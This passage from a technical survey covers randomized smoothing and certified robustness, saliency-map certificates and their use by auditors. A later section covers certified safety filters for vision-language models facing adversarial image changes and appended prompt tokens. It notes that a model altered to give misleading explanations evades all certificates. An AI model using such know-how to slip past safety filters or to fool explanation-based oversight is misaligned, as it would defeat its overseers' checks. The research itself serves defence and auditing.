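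*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports how much noise training matters. With $\sigma = 0.5$, ordinary randomized smoothing labelled 56.5% of ImageNet pictures correctly after noise training and 0.4% without it. On CIFAR-10, it labelled 63.4% correctly after noise training and 8.4% without it, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

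One can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a denoiser, a network that estimates the clean picture from the noisy one, in front of it. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports results for such a system, which Carlini and colleagues built from a diffusion model (the kind of network behind many image generators) and a large vision transformer. At $\sigma = 0.5$, it certified the correct label for 64.4% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, compared with 46% for the noise-trained ResNet-50 in the table. The newer classifier is also stronger, so the denoiser doesn't account for the whole improvement. Computing a SmoothGrad map of this system would require differentiating through the denoiser as well, and the map would describe the two networks together.

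SmoothGrad usually runs on a network without any retraining. Noise of 0.1 to 0.2 is milder than 0.5, but on some noisy copies the network may no longer predict the class the map is meant to explain, and SmoothGrad still includes those copies in its average. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise during training also sharpened the maps, and that adding it both in training and when computing the map gave the cleanest results. A noise-trained network would therefore suit both certification and explanation. But because it is a different network from the original, its maps are little help in explaining a model already in use.

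### How the number of copies caps the radius

As with the pixel votes at a threshold of 95%, even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt about the true share. At a permitted failure rate of 0.001, $n$ agreeing copies rule out only shares below $0.001^{1/n}$, because a label with a true share of $p$ wins all $n$ votes with probability $p^n$. The largest radius one can certify is therefore

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.001^{1/n}\right)$$

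The largest radius that can be certified is $1.1\sigma$ with 50 noisy copies, $1.5\sigma$ with 100, $2.5\sigma$ with 1,000, $3.2\sigma$ with 10,000 and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. A million copies would raise it only to $4.3\sigma$. This cap explains the sudden zeros in the accuracy table. With 100,000 copies, no radius above 0.95 can be certified for the classifier with $\sigma = 0.25$, however stable its label is.

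Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies. Predicting a label without a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, and the classifier was right on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. However, near the edge of the certified radius, an attacker can bring the vote close to a tie. This does not change the smoothed classifier's label, but it can make the prediction procedure abstain most of the time.

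Pixel certificates have a lower cap on their radius because they must hold for all pixels at once. Bonferroni's correction for 50,176 pixels lowers the cap from $1.5\sigma$ to $0.98\sigma$ with 100 copies, but only from $3.8\sigma$ to $3.6\sigma$ with 100,000. At $\sigma = 0.15$, 100,000 copies would allow certified radii of up to 0.54, about the size of the smaller label certificates. Pixels would need nearly unanimous votes to reach that radius, and Anani and colleagues found that for most methods the certified share already shrinks when the radius increases modestly.

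Computation is the other obstacle. A gradient map requires a backward pass for every noisy copy. With RISE's 6,000 masks, 100,000 copies would take 600 million model runs per picture.

### Limits in high dimension

Cohen's formula does not include the number of input values, $n$, but the length of the noise vector grows as $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. For an ImageNet picture and $\sigma = 0.5$, this length is 194, while the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify is 1.9. The noise is therefore about a hundred times as large as the largest attack the certificate can rule out. *Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) describes this mismatch as a basic difficulty of the method.

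Cohen and colleagues answer that larger pictures tolerate more noise. When a picture's height and width are doubled, averaging each two-by-two block of pixels recovers the smaller version with half the noise. The larger picture can therefore take twice the noise scale, which doubles the certified radius. But the number of values $n$ quadruples, so $\sqrt{n}$ doubles as well. For a change spread evenly over the whole picture, the guarantee in grey levels per value stays the same.

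A different kind of noise does not remove the problem. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a large class of noise distributions in which the noise for each input value is drawn independently from the same distribution. When the change to each value is limited separately, as in the attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues, the largest change that one can certify for an input with $n$ values shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ at best. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, while uniform noise from a cube does worse, at $1/n$.

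This result about labels also applies to a vote on whether a pixel belongs to the top K, because the outcome is a label with two values. This gives further reason to doubt the guarantees that Liu and colleagues claimed for maps under changes of 0.02 to 0.04 to every value. With noise of 0.1, the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate suggests a limit nearer 0.001.

Some statements of the limit are too pessimistic about Euclidean distance. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues, under which the Euclidean radius is less than

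$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{n}}\,\Psi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A}{1-5\times10^{-7}}\right)$$

Here $\Psi^{-1}(p)$ is the radius of the ball that contains a share $p$ of the noise. For Gaussian noise at a fixed σ, this radius is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which cancels the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ and limits the certified radius to roughly $5\sigma$ in any dimension. This limit doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, although the paper concludes from the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ that the certified radius does. The cap from 100,000 copies is tighter than this limit.

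The main constraint is how much noise can be added to a picture before neither a person nor a network can tell what it shows. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) summarises a result by Blum and colleagues showing that certifying high-dimensional images takes so much noise that the classifier becomes trivial. For example, certifying a label against a change of 8 grey levels in every value would need $\sigma = 3.2$, even if all 100,000 votes agreed.

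### Choosing the noise for each picture

No noise scale is best for every picture, but trying several on each picture and reporting the largest radius does not give a valid certificate. The altered picture might lead to a different choice of noise, which is also a problem for AdaptGrad.

Sun and colleagues fix this by also certifying the choice of noise scale. (Their method is unrelated to the 2024 paper with a similar name.) A first smoothed classifier picks a noise scale for the picture from a short list, such as 0.5 and 1.0. Because it is smoothed, Cohen's theorem gives a radius within which its pick cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the picture using the chosen noise scale. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii, and their failure probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method took 22.6 seconds per picture, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

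The table compares it with two fixed noise scales and with Multiscale, an earlier method for adapting the noise. All use 10,000 copies, and the figures are percentages of ImageNet pictures with a correct, certified label.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
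| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The method beats Multiscale at the middle radii by 3 to 7 percentage points. The paper's figures of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% are relative improvements. At every radius in the table, though, at least one fixed noise scale does better than the method. Its benefit is that a single system works tolerably at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the method does beat the fixed scales at radii of 1.75 and above.

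This idea would carry over to a map. Within the region where the chosen noise cannot change, the map averages the same function over the same noise, so the top-K and pixel certificates both hold there. Map certificates cover such small distances that this extra condition would hardly matter. If the classifier that picks the noise is itself smoothed with $\sigma = 1$, a 54% vote share fixes its choice out to a distance of 0.10. Choosing a training objective for that classifier is harder. Sun and colleagues train it to find the noise that gives the label the largest radius, but training it to maximise the certified share of a map would reward any noise that turns the map into a constant pattern.

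### Certifying with fewer runs

Lin and colleagues try to avoid the noisy copies by running the network once on the clean picture and approximating everything before its last layer by a linear function. Gaussian noise on the input then gives approximately Gaussian class scores, which they convert into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1. They sample from it, which takes almost no computation, and replace $p_A$ in Cohen's formula with the share of samples in which the leading class wins. An ImageNet certificate takes 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5. On a Raspberry Pi, a small cheap computer, one CIFAR-10 certificate takes 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

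The reported accuracy is also so much higher that it casts doubt on the method. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the method labels 85.4% of pictures correctly using a network trained without noise. Under the same noise, such a network gets only 8.4% right when its actual votes are counted. The two figures cannot both be accuracies of the same smoothed classifier. The confidence limit accounts for sampling from the Dirichlet distribution, but not for the error of replacing the network with a linear function, which can be very large when the noise moves the input so far. The paper bounds the error of the Dirichlet step only when the class scores vary little, and it does not subtract that error from the radius. The method therefore certifies a simplified model of the network.

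Treating the network as linear near the image removes the variation in gradients that smoothing a saliency map is meant to average out. A linear function has the same gradient at every noisy copy, so the averaged gradient of each class score would equal the gradient at the original image.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use fewer network runs by openly accepting a weaker guarantee. They compute full certificates for a few hundred unlabelled pictures, then choose a confidence threshold that the network rarely exceeds on one noisy copy of a picture if the full certificate fails for that picture. A new picture needs 50 noisy copies to determine its label and one more to check the threshold, instead of 2,000. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a radius of 0.14, 56% of ImageNet pictures passed this test, against 70% for the full certificate.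 At a radius of 0.5, 29% passed, against 55% for the full certificate, and at 0.75 none passed the test.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of all future pictures are both approved and open to a change of label within the radius. If the test approves 56% of pictures, up to 9% of its approvals could therefore be wrong. The guarantee does not hold separately for each class, and it assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the calibration set.

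The scheme works for any yes-or-no certificate, so it could approve a statement such as "at least 60% of the top pixels stay in the top K". Someone would first have to find a quantity, computable from one or a few noisy copies, that predicts when the statement holds. The weaker guarantee is less attractive for individual pixels, because a 5% error rate over 50,176 pixels permits about 2,500 false approvals in one picture. These could all lie along the edge of the highlighted region, where a viewer most needs to know what is stable. The radius would not grow in either case, because the full certificate limits what the faster test can approve.

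### Noise on selected features or selected copies

Another way to ease the trade-off is to add noise only to features an attacker can change. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) applies this to language models that detect attacks from descriptions of network traffic. An intruder can choose the size and timing of the packets they send, but not how the server replies. Li therefore adds noise only to the 14 to 27 features, depending on the dataset, that the intruder controls, and certifies robustness only to changes in those features.

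Training on noisy examples again mattered most. On two datasets, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 200 copies, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 14% to 57% for models trained on clean data and 68% to 100% for noise-trained models. On a third dataset, the noise-trained models stayed at 10% or below until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised them to 76% and 69%. On one dataset, the targeted noise gained 4 to 19 points over a model trained and tested with noise on every feature. Noise on the same number of randomly chosen features came within 2 points of the targeted noise on average. The accuracy gain therefore seems to depend little on which features receive the noise, but a certificate is useful against the intruder only if it covers the intruder's own features.

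Several of the median radii are 0.456, the maximum possible with 200 copies at this noise scale. In those cases at least half of the certified inputs had unanimous votes, and more copies might have given larger radii. The same radius also allows larger changes per feature when there are fewer features. Spread evenly over 14 features, a radius of 0.456 allows each to move by 0.12, compared with 0.001 over an ImageNet picture.

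The noise can be restricted in this way for explanations too, without any new theory, because the theorems hold within the chosen features just as they do in the full input. An analyst could certify that an intruder cannot push a given feature out of the top five reasons for an alarm. This suits records in which different parties control different fields, but it helps little with photographs, where an attacker can usually change any pixel.

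*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that discarding noisy copies that look unrealistic or leave the network unsure can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten, and "gazelle" wins 90% of the rest. Then only 9% of all copies were both kept and labelled "gazelle", and the share kept can itself change when the picture changes. In one of the paper's examples, with $\sigma = 1$, a filter keeps only copies on which the classifier is more than 90% confident. Applying the usual formula to the remaining copies' votes gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.10. Counting votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones, makes the certificate valid again.

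The usual formula still holds if the filter keeps a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Pictures whose values all lie between 0 and 1 form such a region. One could therefore avoid the out-of-range copies that Zhou and colleagues found in SmoothGrad by drawing each value from a bell curve cut off at 0 and 1, rather than adjusting the noise scale to each pixel as their AdaptGrad does. The certificates for top-K overlap and for pixel votes would keep their full radius. As with AdaptGrad, though, the averaged gradient would no longer be the exact gradient of the smoothed score.

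## What people who oversee AI systems can rely on

Several groups might use a smoothed or certified explanation to oversee a model. Auditors check a finished model for a particular fault, such as relying on the background of a photograph. Developers look for the cause of an error so they can fix it. Operators, such as doctors or content moderators, decide whether to accept a single output. The papers that introduce the certificates seldom include guidance for these users, so readers mostly have to infer which certificate suits which need from the assumptions of each theorem.

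### Which certificate covers which change

| What changes | Certificates that apply | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The input, slightly | Top-K overlap and pixel votes for the map, Cohen's theorem for the label | Most published attacks are larger than the certified radius of the map |
| Which parts of the input the model can see | Multiplicative smoothing, soft stability | A few added features, or random additions only |
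| The examples used to find a circuit | *Certified Circuits* | Often a single edit |
| The model, through retraining | None | Every certificate assumes fixed weights |
| The explanation method | None | Every certificate assumes one method |

A certificate holds only for the weights it was computed with, so an operator whose supplier updates the model has to discard the old certificates and compute new ones. Ye and Farnia's stability bound covers retraining, but it limits only an expected distance, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular map.

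A map can also change after retraining because the new model relies on different features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Suppose two measurements are interchangeable, and one trained model relies on the first while an equally accurate one relies on the second. A faithful ranking would differ between the two models, so it would not be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. An auditor should therefore not assume that a map is wrong just because it changed with the new version.

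Explanation methods can disagree about the same model and picture. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly three methods concentrated on the chest in X-rays. For a vision transformer, LIME and SHAP scores correlated with each other at 0.51 to 0.62, but Grad-CAM scores correlated with either at no more than 0.22. Certifying any one of these maps would not have revealed the disagreement. The circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they compare the circuit with the network directly, whichever algorithm produced it, though two different circuits could still both pass.

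No certificate protects against a model altered to give misleading explanations, because a misleading explanation can be as stable as an accurate one.

### Matching the noise to the task

Ye and Farnia advise choosing the amount of noise according to the map's purpose. For debugging a misclassification, they recommend little noise, which keeps the map faithful to the network, because the cause may be peculiar to that network. Discovering a general phenomenon, such as a sign of anaemia in the retina, requires more noise so that the map is stable across training sets.

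The infidelity result of Yeh and colleagues lets developers choose the noise scale more exactly for some questions. If a camera adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, and a developer wants to know which pixels make the score fluctuate, the best noise scale is 0.03.

For general discoveries, smoothing takes less compute than training several networks and keeping the features that recur. But it is an imperfect substitute, because most of the top pixels still differed between Ye and Farnia's networks after smoothing.

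Operators should not choose the noise level σ themselves. If a smoothed classifier makes the decision, its σ is already fixed, and the map should use the same value. Otherwise, someone should set σ before the operator sees any maps, because a person who can adjust the noise until the map looks sensible may find support for a wrong decision. Auditors usually ask about one particular model, so they need maps that are faithful to that model even when no error has occurred.

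### An auditor checks for a background cue

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier recognises cows partly by the grass behind them. In one 224-by-224 picture, grass covers 60% of the area, or about 30,000 pixels. The auditor computes one SmoothGrad map with σ = 0.02 and another with σ = 0.2.

The low-noise map shows how the network responds to faint changes in the image. If the network responds to the texture of grass, the map may highlight the grass, though probably among many specks. But the map can miss a cue if the network's response to it has levelled off. Slightly more or less grass may then make no difference, even though removing the grass would change the label.

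The high-noise map can miss the texture. Many networks first process small patches, such as 3 by 3 pixels with 27 colour values. If the texture changes each value by 0.05, the pattern has a Euclidean length of $0.05\sqrt{27} \approx 0.26$. Noise with σ = 0.02 moves the patch along this pattern by about 0.02, so the texture stands out. At σ = 0.2 the movement is about 0.2, so a detector for that patch can hardly distinguish grass from noise. The map then describes how the network behaves when it cannot recognise the grass. It might show a clean outline of the cow, which might lead the auditor to clear the model wrongly.

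Neither map would show some uses of colour. Suppose the background's colour raises the network's score by the maximum amount whenever the background is, on average, at least 0.1 greener than grey, and the grass in this picture makes it 0.3 greener. The noise is independent for each pixel, so it nearly cancels over 30,000 pixels, moving the average by only about 0.001 even at σ = 0.2. Small changes in the colour therefore don't affect the score on any noisy copy, and the grass gets no importance for its colour at either noise scale. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the related point that when cues overlap in the picture, such as background texture and a colour cast, their separate importance is hard to judge from a heatmap.

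A certificate does not help the auditor choose between the maps. With pixel votes and a 75% threshold, the certified radius is 0.013 at σ = 0.02 and 0.13 at σ = 0.2, so the larger guarantee goes to the map that may have lost the texture. Either map needs some details alongside it:

| Report with the map | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Noise scale σ | It sets the size of the changes that the map describes |
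| Number of noisy copies and confidence level | With too few copies, specks may be sampling error, and the radius has a low cap |
| Certified radius and the kind of change it covers | "Stable" has no definite meaning without them |
| Abstention rate, for the whole picture and for the background | A background on which the method abstains is undecided, which is different from unimportant |
| Model explained, including its version | A high-noise map may describe the smoothed classifier better than the one in use |

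The auditor can also test the background directly, which gives stronger evidence than either map. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses two kinds of test picture. One keeps the object and replaces everything else with the dataset's average colour, and the other keeps the background and fills the object's place with that colour, so that the object's shape does not leak into the test. If the classifier labels grass without a cow as "cow", it relies on the grass. As with soft stability, 150 samples are enough for a rough estimate of how often this happens. A map is still useful earlier in the audit for choosing which cues to test.

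### Whether maps help people find faults

The auditor in this example already suspected the grass. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case in which the auditor doesn't know which cue to look for. They trained models to rely on a planted cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the cue's class.

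They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the study tested TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names, and influence functions, which list the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

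| Explanation | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty model, but the median rating was still neutral, even with a warning. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the model.

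Adebayo and colleagues compared SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that marks only the planted tag. On dog pictures containing the tag, the structural similarity was 0.76 for a faulty model that relied on the tag and 0.73 for a sound model that ignored it. Seeing the tag highlighted in a map was therefore hardly any evidence that the model used it. Background blur was the hardest cue to detect, and every attribution method they tried performed poorly on it.

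One recommendation for checking a suspected visible cue is to compute explanation maps on pictures that contain it, for the class associated with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows why the choice of pictures matters. In one case, a planted patch caused a misclassification, but the misclassified picture did not contain the patch, so its Grad-CAM map could not show it. Finding the cause required looking at the training pictures.

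*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from models with and without a cue, and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But an auditor usually has only one model, and a person may not notice a difference that a computer can measure. Examining many maps together seems more practical. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a technique that groups similar heatmaps and picks out unusual groups. This technique exposed a horse classifier's reliance on photographers' watermarks. People still have to judge whether an unusual group reflects a fault.

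*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical reason for caution. Its main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. The theorem shows that, in the worst case over models, using such a score to decide whether a model responds to a feature near a given input is no better than guessing, because the rate of correct detections cannot exceed the rate of false alarms.

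The proof relies on the reference inputs. Changing a model far from the input in question can give the feature any desired score without altering the model's behaviour near that input. The plain gradient uses no reference inputs, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it answers the question correctly for sufficiently small changes. The theorem does not apply to SmoothGrad either, because SmoothGrad is not complete.

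They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to predict how the output would respond when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SmoothGrad, LIME and the plain gradient did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods came close to guessing. The image tests concerned single pixels, where gradient maps are weakest, so they do not rule out useful information about whole regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) similarly proves that scores for individual features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but that scores for groups can succeed.

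Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output cannot change faster than a known rate, any sizeable effect extends over a range of inputs, and random queries will eventually land in that range. For a watermark of ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An auditor who already has a specific comparison to test, such as grass against no grass, needs far fewer runs.

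### Checking single decisions

Operators need to know whether a given output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether maps can help, using two networks trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital. They examined 303,768 decisions per network across that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks reported were false. They measured a map's plausibility by dividing the share of the map inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers.

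Adding this measure to an error detector based on the network's confidence never improved it by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the convolutional network, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the original hospital and more often right in Vietnam, so the measure made the detector worse in Vietnam. Keeping the half of this network's findings with the highest confidence lowered the share that were false in Vietnam from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps lowered it to 50%. The maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP without noise averaging. No doctors looked at them, and a doctor might notice something that a measure of concentration misses.

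Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* rated saliency maps the least effective explanation overall. One objected that a map shows where the system is looking "but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports the opposite result. Three radiologists read 912 scans without Grad-CAM maps and then again with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the scans, since the maps always came with the second reading.

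A more faithful map does not necessarily help people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves with highlighted stretches and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. The highlights overlapped the stretch that determined the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. People predicted less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even at 100% overlap, only some participants predicted well above chance.

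People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well those people predicted, except when the highlights were fully correct. This weakens the evidence from *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, in which 65 participants found smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy. The method in that paper smooths the network's internal features during training and does not add noise to the input. The participants may have been right, but their ratings do not show that the smoothed maps helped them find more faults.

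Better decisions don't prove that a map is informative either. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive texts with an AI's help, and highlighting random words improved their decisions too. But uninformative explanations can also make people worse at predicting the model, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found. A fair test of a smoothed map would therefore compare how many faults people find with that map, with a random map and with no map.

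### Language and vision-language models

These methods are hard to apply to text because Gaussian noise requires values that can change slightly, which words cannot do, and Cohen's theorem requires a fixed list of labels, while a language model can write any answer. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the written prompt fixed and add noise to the accompanying image. A second language model then sorts each answer into "harmful" or "harmless", so the votes can be counted as they are for any classifier. This second model can also group answers that mean the same thing.

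One test used LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with harmful requests and σ = 0.5. The average certified radius with 100 noisy copies was about half that with 10,000, roughly in line with the caps of 1.5σ and 3.2σ for those sample sizes. Certification took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000, on four data-centre GPUs. The certificate covers the category of the answer but not its wording, and it does not cover changes to the prompt.

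The judge can also be wrong. Seferis and colleagues prove that the certificate holds at any error rate below one half, but they assume that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers equally often. Suppose it labels 20% of harmful answers as harmless and never mislabels a harmless one. If 45% of the answers are harmless, it will count $0.45 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 56\%$ as harmless. With enough copies, the method would then certify that most answers are harmless when 55% are harmful.

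In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) certify robustness to combined changes in text and image. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace tokens in the part of the prompt where an attacker may append text. An attacker can make the full change allowed in each at the same time, so separate certificates for text and image would not be enough. Their proof therefore ranks all noisy combinations of text and image by a single likelihood ratio, as in Cohen's argument.

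They applied the method to a safety filter, using memes whose text and picture are each harmless but unsafe in combination. On the 100 examples that at least one method could certify, the "unsafe" verdict held on average for image changes up to 3.76 with one appended token. The verdict could withstand an average of 3.07 appended tokens, and the method could certify almost nothing with five or more. The guarantee therefore usually doesn't cover an attacker who can append a whole sentence. When the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the prompt, the average fell to 0.33.

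The image radius is large mainly because the filter calls an input unsafe if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies is classified as unsafe, rather than requiring a majority. At σ = 1, an input whose noisy copies split evenly gets a radius of 3.9 for image changes alone, compared with zero under majority voting. In attacks within the certified limits, about 74% of the noisy copies were classified as safe on average, so a majority vote would have let those inputs through. The low threshold may also make the filter flag many harmless inputs. A full certificate took about 500 seconds per input on one H100 GPU.

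Both methods certify a verdict about an input or an answer, but they don't explain it. For explanations of language models, the closest guarantees are soft stability and *Certified Circuits*. Hiding words suits text better than adding Gaussian noise does, so soft stability could in principle extend to open-ended answers with the help of a judge. Each estimate would take 150 generated answers. It would show which words in the prompt support the answer's category, but not why the model produced that particular wording.
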